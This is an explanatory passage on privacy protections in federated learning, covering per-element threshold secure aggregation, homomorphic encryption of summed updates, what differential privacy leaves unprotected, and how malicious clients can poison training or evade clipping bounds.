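*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that reveals an entry of the sum only if at least t clients contributed a non-zero value to it.

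1. Each client adds an extra mask to its non-zero entries and tells the server which entries those are.
2. The server passes these lists to a small group of users called decryptors, who share the masks with the clients.
3. For each entry with at least t contributors, the decryptors return the total of the masks, and the server subtracts it.

If a malicious server lies about who contributed, the decryptors return masks that do not match those in the sum, and the entry stays hidden. This blocks attacks that make every client except the target send zeros. To save computation, the protocol protects only selected fully connected layers, which make up between 5% and 40% of the update. Suimon and colleagues report little effect on accuracy.

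The server still sees exact sums for all entries that pass the threshold, so differencing still works. With t = 2, both sums in the example with the values 7, 12 and 5 would pass. The threshold also doesn't depend on the size of the values. If three clients send 0.001, 0.001 and 5, the entry passes a threshold of three, but the sum of 5.002 comes almost entirely from one client.

The lists of non-zero entries are a new leak. Suimon and colleagues consider them a minor risk, which may be right for a dense layer of an image classifier. But with a keyboard model's embedding table, the server would learn from the lists which words each phone's owner had typed. Leaving the embedding table outside the protocol would avoid this, but a word that only one person typed would then show up in the sum again, though without being linked to that person.

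### Encryption that hides the sum from the server

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add encrypted updates without decrypting them. In the protocol of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, each client encrypts its update under its own key, the server adds the encrypted updates, and the clients decrypt the total together. Even if the server and all but one of the clients pool what they know, they learn no more about the remaining client than they could infer from the total.

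The protocol adds some noise during decryption, but only to protect the encryption keys. This noise does not hide what the total reveals, which Morona-Mínguez and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

The clients, rather than the server, now see the exact sum. In a group of three hospitals, each can subtract its own update to get the sum of the other two. In a group of two, each gets the other's exact update. The clients also know who took part and which model they used, so over many rounds they can use the same equations a curious server could.

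The server may still receive the finished model. If it also knows the starting model, it can subtract one from the other to get the total of all the rounds' sums, scaled by the learning rate. This gives the server one equation instead of one per round, which reveals much less, but no noise has been deliberately added to the total.

Hiding the sum is most useful when combined with noise. The encryption keeps the server from seeing anything during training, and the noise limits what the partners and later users of the model can infer about a patient.

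### What differential privacy does not cover

Differential privacy does not hide facts that the model would have learned without any one client's data. Suppose hospitals train a model that links a blood marker to a disease. An insurer that knows someone's marker level can use the model to estimate that person's risk, whether or not their record was in the training data. The hospitals trained the model to find such links, and noise strong enough to hide them would make the model useless.

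The noisy sum can also reveal facts shared by a group. If 500 employees of a company type the code name of a secret product, their phones together can shift the sum by up to 500C. With σ = 3.73 and C = 1, that is 134 standard deviations, even though each phone separately has ε = 1. To protect households or companies, designers must treat each one as a single unit and add more noise.

Clients can also poison the model by sending harmful updates. Differential privacy gives limited protection against this, because one client that respects the clipping bound can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from an additive δ. The protection weakens quickly as more clients work together.

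A dishonest client may also ignore the clipping bound. If client 3 sends 50 instead of 5, a server using basic secure aggregation receives a total of 69 and cannot identify the client responsible. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues note that one such client can prevent training from converging when updates are averaged. Medians and trimmed means, which discard extreme values, are less affected, but it is unclear whether they work with existing secure aggregation protocols.

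Clients could prove cryptographically that their updates are within the length bound, or a program in attested hardware could clip the updates. Neither method would stop a group of clients from sending harmful updates within the bound in every round.
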